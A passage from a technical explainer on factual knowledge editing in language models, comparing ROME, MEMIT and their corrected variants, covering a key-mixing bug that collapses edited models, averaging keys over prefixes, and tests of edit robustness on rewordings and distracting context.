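MEMIT recovers part of this loss by editing several layers. It first searches for a vector δ to add to the residual stream at the last subject token after the highest edited layer (layer 8 in GPT-J). The search maximizes the new object's probability over prefixed prompts, much as ROME's does. The published formula has no penalty for essence drift, but *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists a KL coefficient of 0.0625 among the MEMIT settings it uses,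 so implementations evidently include one. Meng and colleagues cap the length of δ at a fraction of the length of the vector it modifies, three quarters in GPT-J and three tenths in GPT-NeoX. ROME's published loss has no such cap.

MEMIT then works upward from layer 3. It changes that layer's weights to produce a sixth of δ, then runs the model again and measures how much is still missing. It repeats this at each layer, aiming for a fifth of the remainder at layer 4, a quarter of what is missing after that at layer 5, and so on up to layer 8, where it aims for all that is left. If every update produced exactly the intended change, each layer would contribute a sixth of δ. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make a model more robust.

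Suppose instead that each layer delivers only half, and that its contribution reaches layer 8 unaltered. The missing part after all six layers is

(11/12)(9/10)(7/8)(5/6)(3/4)(1/2) = 0.23

so the edit prompt ends up with 77% of δ, compared with 50% from a single layer. An alias whose key receives half as much as k* in every layer would end up with about 38%. In reality the alias could do worse than that, because the edits to lower layers shift the subject's own vector more than the alias's, which may push their keys apart in the layers above.

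The measurement after each layer is essential. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states explicitly that MEMIT recomputes the remaining change after every update. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* instead uses the same numerator for all layers. Taken literally, the layers' target changes would then total 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.45 times the intended change.

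Meng and colleagues found that raising λ on GPT-J improved specificity and fluency but reduced efficacy and generalization, with the best combined score at around 10,000. A smaller λ is therefore one way to strengthen an edit on rewordings, but it also disturbs other facts more. They also found that ROME generalized better than MEMIT for small numbers of edits, with slightly lower specificity, and suggested that ROME's exact condition was the likely reason. The algebra supports this explanation, since a weaker edit leaves less margin when a key retrieves only part of it. But the methods also differ in other ways, including the number of layers they edit and the cap on δ.

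*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) separates the effect of the constraint from the other differences between ROME and MEMIT by introducing EMMET, which imposes ROME's exact constraint on a whole batch of edits. The paper reports that EMMET performs about as well as MEMIT, so the choice between an exact and a soft constraint seems to matter less than comparing ROME with MEMIT would suggest.

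MEMIT handles large numbers of edits better than ROME. In the 2022 tests on GPT-J, ROME did well up to 10 successive edits and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, its efficacy, generalization and specificity were all about 50% under the comparison rule, which is chance level. MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the same measures. Those 10,000 edits took MEMIT 7.4 hours, including 6.5 hours to search for the δ vectors. The searches could run in parallel because they are independent.

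### When the formula mixes two keys

ROME's formula contains k* four times, and the derivation requires the same vector each time. The released code, as noted earlier, mixes the averaged key k* with the bare key, here k_b. Gupta and colleagues write out what it computed:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk_b)(C^-1 k*)^T / ((C^-1 k*)^T k_b)

Multiplying this matrix by k_b still gives exactly v*, so the bare edit prompt retrieves the full new value and efficacy scores are very high. That may be why the fault stayed in widely used code for two years.

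The damage comes from the denominator. With one key throughout, it is k*^T C^-1 k*, which is always positive. With two keys it is the whitened similarity between them, which can be tiny or even negative. Every other key k' now receives

k'^T C^-1 k* / (k_b^T C^-1 k*)

times the change. Take the earlier example again, with the averaged key at (2, 1). If the bare key is (2, 0.8), the denominator is 1.8 and the averaged key receives 1.1 times the change, which is harmless. If the bare key is (2, −0.9), the denominator falls to 0.1 and the averaged key receives 20 times the change.

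Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models in *The Fall of ROME*. They compared CounterFact edits already known to wreck a model with 1,000 edits chosen at random from the rest of the dataset. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in absolute value for the edits that wrecked the model and 9.60 for the random ones. The numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

The table shows these denominators for three models, along with the highest perplexity that any single destructive edit caused. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. C-ROME (Consistent-ROME) is the researchers' corrected version, which uses the averaged key in all four places.

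| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, destructive edits | Perplexity before editing | After ROME | After C-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 |
| Llama-2-7b | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 |

On GPT-2 XL, the denominator for a destructive edit is 240 times smaller than for a normal one. All else being equal, this makes the weight change 240 times larger. A key that would normally receive a negligible 1% of an edit now receives 2.4 times the full change. The model multiplies W by a key at every token, so its output also goes wrong on ordinary text that doesn't mention the subject.

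Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Gupta and colleagues found the same fault independently, in a paper posted in March 2024. The corrected version from Gupta and colleagues, r-ROME, also uses the averaged key throughout, while a variant called p-ROME uses the bare key throughout. The correction matters most for long sequences of edits, where a single destructive edit is enough to ruin the model. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 62.4% with the original code and 97.9% with r-ROME. Specificity with r-ROME was only 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model, so damage still accumulates.

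Later work gives a more pessimistic account of that remaining damage. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports that editing a model's parameters consistently harms its core abilities. A simple baseline that retrieves the new facts instead of editing the parameters did better in every condition tested. Fixing the formula prevents a sudden collapse with a specific cause, but it doesn't prevent this more general harm.

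### Names at the very start of the prompt

The two keys nearly always agree closely enough, but for a few facts they hardly agree at all. In almost all the destructive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The only exceptions were a few subjects in GPT-J, such as "Jackson Jackson".

The first token of a text is unusual because it has nothing before it to attend to. Yang and colleagues found that its key lies in a different region from the keys of later tokens, even in prompts unrelated to destructive edits. In the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, first-token keys are nearly the same whatever the word. They lay on average 0.58 from their common center, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. A prefix moves the name away from the first position and gives it a normal key. The averaged key comes mostly from prefixed copies of the name, so for these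 subjects it has little in common with the key of the bare name.

Two further tests suggest that the position is responsible. When the researchers put random text before the prompts of the destructive edits, the subjects' keys moved into the normal region. The anomaly is also absent from the encoder of T5-3B, where attention runs in both directions and the first token can draw on the rest of the text.

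Position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, explain only part of the problem. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding cut the average perplexity after destructive edits to GPT-2 XL from 19,878 to 1,398, but the model was still broken. The same change didn't help GPT-J or Llama 2 at all.

Llama 2, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b have some protection because their tokenizers put a special start-of-text token before every input, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed this token, edits that had destroyed GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also destroyed all three models. If you edit a model with your own script, it's worth checking that the tokenizer adds the start token both when you compute the keys and when you run the edited model.

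Llama-2-7b has 21 destructive edits of its own among the 21,919 CounterFact records. They follow some other pattern, which Yang and colleagues couldn't identify.

### An edit that the bare prompt can't reach

C-ROME prevents the collapse, but for the same subjects the edit mostly doesn't work. On GPT-2 XL its efficacy was 5.19%, or 4 of 77 edits, while for normal facts it was above 90%. The retrieved share explains why. Under C-ROME, the bare key receives

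k_b^T C^-1 k* / (k*^T C^-1 k*)

of the change. The numerator is the very quantity that was the denominator in the faulty code. When it is close to zero, the original ROME makes an enormous weight change to force the new value onto the bare key. C-ROME makes a weight change of normal size, and the bare key retrieves almost none of it. Both failures have the same origin, a bare key that barely resembles the averaged one.

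Yang and colleagues' remedy is to add a random prefix at test time too, whenever the subject would otherwise be the first token. The prompt then produces a key like those in the average. The table gives C-ROME's results in percent for the edits that had been destructive:

| Model | Efficacy, bare prompt | Efficacy, with prefix | Generalization, no added prefix | Generalization, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
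| GPT-2 XL | 5.19 | 100 | 14.29 | 16.88 |
| GPT-J | 30.59 | 100 | 30.77 | 32.94 |
| Llama-2-7b | 18.65 | 12.70 | 12.70 | 12.70 |

The jump to 100% on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is strong evidence for the explanation, since the weights are the same in both columns and only the text before the name differs. Llama 2 doesn't improve, as you would expect if its destructive edits have another cause.

Generalization barely changes, perhaps because many CounterFact rewordings already have text before the name, so an extra prefix corrects little. The score for normal facts on GPT-2 XL was also only 41.88%, far below the 96.4% that Meng and colleagues reported for ROME, though much of that gap probably comes from a stricter scoring rule.

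Adding a prefix at test time is a workaround that depends on whoever writes the prompts, and a user who starts a prompt with a one-word name will still get the old answer. You can detect such a case before changing any weights by computing the retrieved share of the bare key, which takes only one multiplication by C^-1 and two dot products. If the result is close to zero, a correct implementation will write an edit that the bare prompt can't retrieve, and the original ROME code may break the model.

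## Averaging the key over prefixes and what it gains

The person making an edit can't know what text will come before the subject's name when people use the edited model. A key recorded in one text depends partly on that text, so an edit stored at that key should work less well in other texts. ROME and MEMIT therefore record the key after many different prefixes and average the results. Later methods have kept this practice, including *SUIT* (2025), which uses it to improve generalization.

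### A simple model

Suppose that after prefix j the name has the key

k_j = s + e_j

where s is common to all prefixes and e_j varies from one to the next. Anything that every prefix contributes in the same way counts as part of s. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the whitened similarity a^T C^-1 b. The model assumes the following:

- The common part and the varying part have the same whitened size, so ⟨s, s⟩ = ⟨e_j, e_j⟩ = q.
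- The varying parts have no whitened similarity with s or with one another.
- The text before the name at test time adds a part e' of the same kind.

Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, which makes the second assumption more plausible.

With N prefixes, the averaged key is

k* = s + (e_1 + … + e_N)/N

and its whitened similarity with itself is

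⟨k*, k*⟩ = q + N · q/N² = q(1 + 1/N)

A new context has the key k' = s + e'. Since e' has nothing in common with any part of k*, only the common part contributes, and ⟨k', k*⟩ = q. The retrieved share is therefore

q / (q(1 + 1/N)) = N/(N + 1)

A new context gets half of the change when the edit is stored at the key from a single context, and 20/21 of it, or about 95%, when the edit is stored at the mean of 20 keys. The size of e' doesn't affect these fractions. The new context gets less than the full change because the stored key includes a varying part, which averaging shrinks.

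The two parts don't have to be equal in size. If ⟨e, e⟩ is ρ times ⟨s, s⟩, the share becomes 1/(1 + ρ/N).

An alias has its own common part, s'. Suppose its overlap with the original name is 0.4, meaning that ⟨s', s⟩ = 0.4q. The same calculation then gives the alias a share of 0.4 N/(N + 1). This share approaches 0.4 as N grows but never exceeds it, because averaging removes traces of the prefixes but not the difference between the two names.

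| Prefixes averaged | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 4 | Alias, overlap 0.4, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

The first few prefixes bring most of the gain. You can estimate ρ for a name before editing by recording its key after a couple of dozen different texts. The average of ⟨k_i, k_j⟩ over pairs of different texts estimates ⟨s, s⟩, and the average of ⟨k_i, k_i⟩ estimates ⟨s, s⟩ + ⟨e, e⟩. Reaching a share t then takes about ρt/(1 − t) prefixes, so a share of 0.9 takes about 9 prefixes if ρ = 1 and 36 if ρ = 4.

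The model also predicts that averaging makes an edit affect unrelated text more. If C is the average of kk^T over ordinary text, the mean squared share of a ROME edit that ordinary keys receive is 1/⟨k*, k*⟩. Averaging 20 keys lowers ⟨k*, k*⟩ from 2q to 1.05q, which raises the typical (root-mean-square) share on unrelated text by about 38%. Unrelated keys normally receive very little of an edit, so this increase may not matter for one edit, but it could add up over thousands.

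In MEMIT, averaging also weakens the edit at its own key. Each layer delivers ⟨k', k*⟩/(1 + ⟨k*, k*⟩) of the intended change, where the inner products use C_0 in place of C. If the whitened size of a typical GPT-J key is 1.09, the rough figure given earlier, and is split equally between s and e, an edit stored at one key delivers 52% of the change to that key and 26% to a new context. Averaging 20 keys raises the share delivered to new contexts to 35%, but lowers the share delivered to the texts used for the edit to 36%. Spreading the edit over several layers makes up part of this loss.

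### How real keys differ from the model

Yan and colleagues found that adding a long context lowered whitened similarity from 1 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. If we treat these values as shares from a single stored key, ρ ranges from 4 down to 0.11. Equal sizes are therefore a reasonable middle case, but a poor guide to any particular fact. Rephrasing usually brought the similarity below 0.4, sometimes down to the level of a random key. If those rephrasings all put new words before the name, they would act more like the alias in the table than like a new prefix.

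The ordinary cosine suggests that an edit would transfer much better to new wordings. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, compared the keys of the same subject in statements, questions and instructions, and found average cosines between 0.88 and 0.92 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without whitening, a cosine of 0.9 would mean that ρ is only 0.11, so a single key would give a new wording 90% of the edit. For ρ to be 1 after whitening, C^-1 would have to enlarge the varying part nine times as much as the common part.

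Whitening seems to enlarge it. The researchers measured how far the edit's contribution to the layer's output moved when the prompt changed from a statement to another form. The average distance was 26.1 with the usual covariance matrix and 17.4 with the identity matrix instead. The ratio of these numbers isn't a clean measure of the enlargement, since replacing the matrix also changes how strongly MEMIT's soft constraint writes the edit. For a single edit, the distance equals the missing share (1 minus the retrieved share) multiplied by the size of the change at the edited key, so it reflects a retrieval failure. The researchers argue that the high cosines rule out such a failure, but the cosine doesn't reveal it.

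Their mathematical explanation relies on an assumption that fails in the simple model, namely that the difference between two keys of the same subject has no whitened similarity with the edited key. If that were true, both keys would retrieve exactly the same amount, and nothing would be lost. In the simple model, the difference between a new key and the edited one is e' − e_1, which overlaps with the edited key because the edited key contains e_1. Averaging reduces this overlap.

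Prefixed prompts can also share something that the test prompt lacks, such as the words "The headquarters of" in the Gazi University example. If half of the varying part is the same in all the texts used for the edit but absent at test time, the share rises from 0.50 with one text to 0.66 with 20, and can't go above 0.67. Adding more prefixes of the same sort hardly helps at that point, but different ones may.

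The simple model fails completely for one-word names at the start of a prompt, where averaging can prevent the bare prompt from retrieving the edit. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, report the same experiments as *The Fall of ROME*, but with a different result for Llama 2. When the test prompt has a prefix, they report an efficacy of 91.27% on Llama 2's problem cases, while *The Fall of ROME* reports 12.70%. They also note that the subjects in those cases end with a period, which makes the period the last subject token. The evidence therefore conflicts on whether adding a prefix makes these edits work.

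### Averaged keys against bare keys

Gupta and colleagues tested averaging by comparing their two corrected versions of ROME: r-ROME, which uses averaged keys, and p-ROME, which uses bare keys. The table shows their results on 5,000 CounterFact facts, scored by the comparison rule. The lead is how many percentage points higher the new object's probability is than the old one's, averaged over rewordings.

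| Edits | Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Lead on rewordings | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, each on a fresh model | r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 70.86 | 80.62 |
| GPT-J, each on a fresh model | p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 63.01 | 80.00 |
| GPT-2 XL, each on a fresh model | r-ROME | 98.98 | 95.75 | 59.65 | 76.39 |
| GPT-2 XL, each on a fresh model | p-ROME | 99.68 | 88.67 | 46.60 | 76.28 |
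| GPT-J, all in sequence | r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 54.97 | 59.52 |
| GPT-J, all in sequence | p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 55.22 | 52.57 |

For separate edits, averaging adds 2 points of generalization on GPT-J, cutting the share of missed rewordings from 3.0% to 0.9%. On GPT-2 XL it adds 7 points, cutting that share from 11.3% to 4.3%. With 5,000 facts, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The new object's lead also grows by 8 points on GPT-J and 13 on GPT-2 XL.

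Even so, bare keys do far better than a retrieved share of one half might suggest. One reason is the lenient scoring, since half of the new value may be enough to put "Antarctica" ahead of "Europe". Yang and colleagues used a stricter rule to test C-ROME, which makes the same correction as r-ROME, on normal CounterFact facts. They report a generalization of only 50.00% on GPT-J. Scoring that strict would leave much more room to see whether averaging helps or where it falls short.

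Averaged keys also have somewhat of an advantage on CounterFact, because many of its rewordings come after unrelated text, which random prefixes imitate. A rewording that begins with the subject's name produces the bare key exactly, so p-ROME gives it the whole edit. r-ROME may give it slightly more or less, which is why averaging slightly lowers efficacy. On GPT-J, the average lead on the edit prompts is 97.79 points with r-ROME and 99.36 with p-ROME.

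Averaging the key doesn't cause the predicted loss of specificity. Specificity scores are about the same with either key for separate edits, and 7 points higher with averaged keys after 5,000 edits in sequence. This is possibly because CounterFact's specificity prompts resemble the edit prompt in form, often with another name in the same position. A bare key contains whatever that form contributes, so an edit that uses it may affect those prompts more strongly, even if the averaged key is worse on ordinary text.

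The benefit also shrinks over long sequences of edits. After 5,000 edits, the average lead on rewordings is nearly the same for both versions, but on the edit prompts it is 72.14 points with r-ROME and 95.31 with p-ROME. Near the end of the sequence on GPT-J, p-ROME also better preserved the model's performance on other language tasks. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the random prefixes add noise. The order was reversed on GPT-2 XL, so this doesn't give a general reason to prefer bare keys.

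### When the preceding text favors the old answer

Using random prefixes prepares an edit for random text before the prompt. In a real conversation, that text usually relates to the subject, and it may make the model more likely to output the old fact. Park and colleagues built the CHED dataset (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) to test this.

They started from the facts in CounterFact and used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find entities directly connected to the subject, the old object or the new object. For each of these three, they took the ten connected entities that occurred least often in the whole collection, then kept the five most similar to that subject or object. GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence of at most 20 words using each entity, without mentioning the subject or either object. This produced 314,385 sentences for 21,782 facts. Another 326,730 sentences do name the subject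 or one of the objects.

For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence related to the old object is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. The one related to the subject is about Magic Johnson and how point guards play, so it also points towards basketball. The sentences aren't always natural lead-ins. GPT-4o mini rated their coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average over all types was 3.4.

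Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits in each model with MEMIT and placed the sentences before the edit prompts. Their scoring is stricter than the generation rule described earlier. The model continues for up to 50 tokens, and the text must contain the new object but not the old one. The numbers are success rates in percent, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct before editing in the first column and the edited models in the others.

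| Text before the edit prompt | Llama 3, unedited | Llama 3 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Names the subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| Names the old object | 0.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| Names the new object | 40.1 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Related to the subject | 0.9 | 82.2 | 78.0 | 75.5 |
| Related to the old object | 0.9 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 69.3 |
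| Related to the new object | 13.0 | 88.0 | 81.6 | 81.4 |

Text that names the old object cuts success roughly in half on all three models. Text that is only related to the old object lowers success by 15 to 24 points. When the text names the new object, even the unedited Llama 3 gives the "right" answer 40% of the time, presumably because it picks up the word from the text, so a high score in that row is weak evidence that the edit worked.

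Distinctive words cause most of the drop in edit success. On Llama 3, success was 88.0% when text related to the old object contained common related words and 72.7% when it contained rare ones. Putting only the related name before the prompt gave 73.2%, so the rest of the sentence hardly matters.

In some of these failures, the edited model gives the new object first and mentions the old one later. For example, after an edit changed the office of Guillaume Durand, a medieval French bishop, from "bishop" to "pope", one model answered "pope" but then mentioned the bishop of Rome. In a separate test on Llama 3, Park and colleagues checked only the first ten tokens, and MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after text related to the old object, compared with 72.7%. The shorter check probably accounts for much of the difference, so the table overstates how often the new answer fails to appear.

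The ten-token test also compared related text with random text. Success was 92.4% when random sentences replaced those related to the old object, and 88.2% when the replacements were written for the test but used random words. The effect was greater in chat format, with the text in the user's turn and the edit prompt in the assistant's. In this format, MEMIT scored 87.4% after random sentences and 73.9% after related ones.

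This comparison matters for the averaging model because random sentences change the key too. If a shifted key were the main cause of failure, random text should do about as much harm as related text, unless related text shifts the key much further. More likely, related text also affects what happens after retrieval, when the end of the prompt can attend directly to words such as "FIBA", and a better key can't prevent that.

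### Choosing the prefixes

ROME's default prefixes are at most 10 tokens long. *EAMET* (2025) tested MEMIT with 200 CounterFact edits and found that longer text can do more harm. When the text before the prompt grew to 200 tokens, efficacy fell from 84.75% to 66.50% on Llama-2-7B and from 94.2% to 82.25% on DeepSeek-7B, but it hardly fell on Qwen2.5-7B. In the simple model, a strong context does no damage by itself, because e' drops out. But real models normalize the vector before the MLP, so a large contribution from the context shrinks the part that comes from the name. Attention to the extra text could also explain the fall.

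Park and colleagues changed what the prefixes used during the edit are about, rather than taking the obvious step of making them longer. Their method, CoRE (Context Robust Editing), makes two changes to MEMIT, which they tested one after the other.

CoRE-p replaces the neutral prefixes with 15 sentences, five built around the subject, five around the old object and five around the new object. Park and colleagues had found that value vectors vary considerably more across such sentences than across prefixes that begin with words like "The" or "Therefore". They chose 15 because adding more sentences didn't increase the variance much. That is weak evidence about how many prefixes an average needs, since a sample's variance doesn't normally grow with its size. A better reason is that, in the simple model with ρ = 1, 15 prefixes already provide a share of 0.94.

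CoRE-p+r keeps these prefixes and adds a penalty to the search for the new value:

L_prefix = λ/(LD) Σ_ℓ Σ_{i<j} ‖h_i^ℓ − h_j^ℓ‖²

Here h_i^ℓ is the model's internal vector in layer ℓ after prefix i, D is the length of that vector, and L is the number of layers included. The penalty is small if the model processes the edited fact similarly after every prefix. Park and colleagues introduced it because editing with MEMIT had made this processing vary more between contexts. On Llama 3 they edited only layer 3 and applied the penalty to the 28 layers after it, with λ = 0.04. A larger λ tended to preserve the model's general abilities but made the edit less successful without context.

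The next table compares the three versions, again with 1,000 edits and the strict 50-token rule. The rewordings come from CounterFact.

| Model | Test | MEMIT | CoRE-p | CoRE-p+r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Text related to the old object | 72.7 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3 | Text naming the old object | 46.4 | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3 | Rewordings | 73.2 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| Mistral | Text related to the old object | 71.0 | 74.2 | 79.8 |
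| Mistral | Text naming the old object | 50.5 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| Mistral | Rewordings | 72.3 | 71.8 | 77.1 |
| GPT-J | Text related to the old object | 69.3 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| GPT-J | Text naming the old object | 48.9 | 54.3 | 59.0 |
| GPT-J | Rewordings | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.7 |

Related prefixes help on every model when the test prompt comes after text related to the old object. Similarity between the prefixes and the test text doesn't fully explain this gain, because CoRE builds its prefixes around the subject and the objects, and the test text never names them. For rewordings, the new prefixes alone help clearly only on Llama 3. With 1,000 edits, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance, so CoRE-p's half-point loss on Mistral is no evidence of harm, and its two-point gain on GPT-J is only weak evidence of a benefit.

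Specificity barely changes on Llama 3 (34.7% with MEMIT, 34.8% with CoRE-p+r) and Mistral (25.9% and 25.6%), and falls from 26.3% to 24.8% on GPT-J. On zsRE, which consists of questions without added context, CoRE hardly differs from MEMIT, with generalization 1.4 points higher on Llama 3, identical on Mistral and 0.7 points lower on GPT-J. CoRE seems to help specifically with distracting text, and much less with new wording.

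In the same experiments, the edits that best resisted distracting context were in damaged models. EMMET's edits to Llama 3 still succeeded 78.0% of the time after text naming the old object, far more often than CoRE's. But specificity was 14.7%, and the average score on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9% to 7.4%. An edit that overrides everything around it will also override distracting text, so context scores should be read alongside specificity scores.

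### Is it the key or the value?

CoRE doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better keys, because CoRE-p changes the prefixes for both the key and the value. The penalty added in CoRE-p+r acts only on the search for the value. On Llama 3, where the edit involves a single layer, the key is the same with or without the penalty. On Mistral, changing the prefixes brought no gain on rewordings, and the whole rise from 71.8% to 77.1% came when the penalty was added. This suggests that a better value helped, at least on Mistral.

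*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) adapts ROME to two masked diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. These models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and attend in both directions, so words after the subject's name affect its key too. The basic version of the method averages over texts placed before and after the statement, much as ROME does with prefixes. The full version, Multi-View Edit, also averages over copies of the statement in which 40% or 70% of the relation's words are masked.

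On CounterFact, the masked copies raised generalization from 53.65% to 67.92% on LLaDA and from 72.05% to 99.24% on Dream. Specificity rose by more than 16 points on LLaDA and fell by about 1.5 points on Dream. But the same texts supply both the averaged key and the value, so these scores have the same ambiguity as CoRE's.

Guo and colleagues also measured the retrieved share itself, which they call trigger strength, across 1,000 edits to LLaDA. The edits came from BAKE, a dataset that also includes questions about each fact in reverse, starting from the object. On paraphrases, the share was between 0.61 and 0.62 for both the simplest version and the full one, but the new object's advantage over the old one, measured in log probability, was more than twice as large with the full version. The wider range of texts must therefore have helped without raising the share. The most likely explanation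 is a more robust value, though the full version also writes a separate association for the reverse direction, which might contribute.

Comparing r-ROME with p-ROME is still the more direct way to measure key averaging, because the two differ only in the key used in the update formula. The results cover two older models, short random prefixes and a lenient scoring rule. Repeating the comparison on a current model with CoRE's prefixes would take four runs, one for each combination of neutral or related texts for the key and for the value. Scoring all four by the generation rule would show whether related texts are worth the effort for the key or for the value.

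The reverse questions in BAKE also show the limit that the simple model predicts for aliases. A prompt that names the object instead of the subject retrieves only 0.08 of an edit stored at the subject's key. Writing a second association at a key computed from the object raised the share to 0.56, and using the full set of masked texts raised it to 0.61. Nearly all of the improvement came from storing the edit at a key that the prompt could produce.

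## Testing the edit on reworded prompts

Even if you average the key carefully, you still need to test the finished edit on other wordings. It helps to sort the rewordings first by whether they change the key, because the two kinds test quite different things.

### A test in three parts

These sample prompts are for the edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica, made with the prompt "Slovenia belongs to the continent of".

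| What is new | Sample prompt | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Words after the name | Slovenia is a country on the continent of | Same |
| Words before the name | The continent that includes Slovenia is | Changed |
| A question or instruction instead of a statement | Which continent does Slovenia belong to? | Usually changed |

Testers should first run every prompt on the unedited model and drop any that it doesn't answer with "Europe". If a prompt never brought out the old fact, its failure to bring out the new one means little. After the edit, they should record whether each answer contains the new object, the old one or neither. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* does this by generating only as many tokens as the longer of the two objects has, then checking that text against both. An answer of "Europe" suggests that the edit was too weak for the prompt. An answer with neither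 object suggests that the prompt led the model to write about something else.

If a reworded prompt adds new words only after the name, it retrieves as much of the edit as the original prompt does, so any failure must come from later processing. Success shows that the value works in another wording, but it is no evidence that the key would still match if the name or the words before it changed.

Even when the edit is fully retrieved, the model can fail to give the new object. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct with negated prompts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", with "English" as the new object. Removing the "not" doesn't change the key. On CounterFact, the model gave the new object for 97.8% of the negated prompts and 81.5% of the plain ones. On Wiki-CounterFact, the figures were 73.7% and 43.6%. Some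 of this drop is desirable because the two prompts mean opposite things, but it shows that one word after the name can change the answer.

New words before the name can make an edit fail by lowering the retrieved share or by affecting later processing, as the distracting sentences in CHED seem to. If an edit passes with new words after the name but fails with new words before it, the earlier words matter, but the result doesn't show which of these effects caused the failure. A pass shows only that the retrieved share was large enough, and that share may be well below 1. It's worth testing both unrelated text before the original prompt and prompts that move the relation in front of the name, since the two may shift the key by very different amounts.

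A question changes the key if it puts words before the name. It also changes the form of the answer, so the model might start with "It is in" instead of a continent. You can separate these effects with "Slovenia belongs to which continent?", which is a question but keeps the original key. With a chat model, every prompt, including the edit prompt, should use the same chat format.

### Paraphrases and long unrelated text

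Yan and colleagues tested single edits on models that were current in 2024. They randomly chose 400 facts that the unedited model completed correctly. They applied each edit to a fresh model and counted it as a success if the new object was the most probable continuation. For long unrelated text, they used 512-token passages from Wikipedia. They also changed the subjects' names, which is a separate problem.

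The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. Yan and colleagues didn't report paraphrase scores for zsRE.

| Model | Method | CounterFact, edit prompt | CounterFact, paraphrases | CounterFact, long text | zsRE, edit prompt | zsRE, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 100.0 | 63.8 | 89.8 | 92.1 | 68.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 71.9 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
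| Mistral-7B | ROME | 99.9 | 69.1 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 99.7 | 76.8 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 99.6 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 98.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 75.6 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 88.8 |

On CounterFact, paraphrasing a prompt does much more harm than adding 512 tokens of unrelated text. With ROME on Llama 2, paraphrasing lowers the edit's success rate by 36 points, and the unrelated text lowers it by 10. The same researchers found that such text reduces whitened similarity to between 0.2 and 0.9 of its original value. If nine in ten edits still succeed, part of the original similarity must often be enough for an edit to work.

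It's harder to say why the paraphrases fail, because the published score combines different kinds. Some probably keep the name at the start and retrieve the whole edit, while others put new words before the name. The scoring may also contribute, since an open-ended paraphrase can count as a failure even if the edit is intact. Yan and colleagues checked that the unedited model knew each fact when given the original prompt, but it may not have completed the paraphrase with the old object.

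Long text reduces success more on zsRE, where ROME's success rate falls by 20 to 24 points. The zsRE edits also have a lower success rate on the edit prompt itself, so they may be weaker to begin with.

MEMIT beat ROME on paraphrases by 6 to 8 points on all three models. In 2022, Meng and colleagues had found the opposite for small numbers of edits, using an older model and a more lenient scoring rule. MEMIT's specificity was a little lower, at 91.2% on Llama 2 compared with 96.1% for ROME. Using the corrected version of ROME made little difference, and it scored 62.1% on paraphrases.

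### Questions and instructions

For *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets. In one experiment, they put task instructions before each question, which changes the key, but left the question itself unchanged. On Llama-3-8B, with teacher forcing, this lowered ROME's score from 98.5% to 93.0% and MEMIT's from 96.5% to 90.7%. Instructions usually improve the unedited model's answers, so the drop probably comes from the edit.

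When the model wrote until it stopped by itself, the same instructions raised the scores from 47.8% to 55.6% for ROME and from 46.1% to 52.9% for MEMIT. Instructions seem to help the model stop after the answer, and here that outweighed any harm to the edit. A test that changes both the prompt and the stopping rule can't separate their effects.

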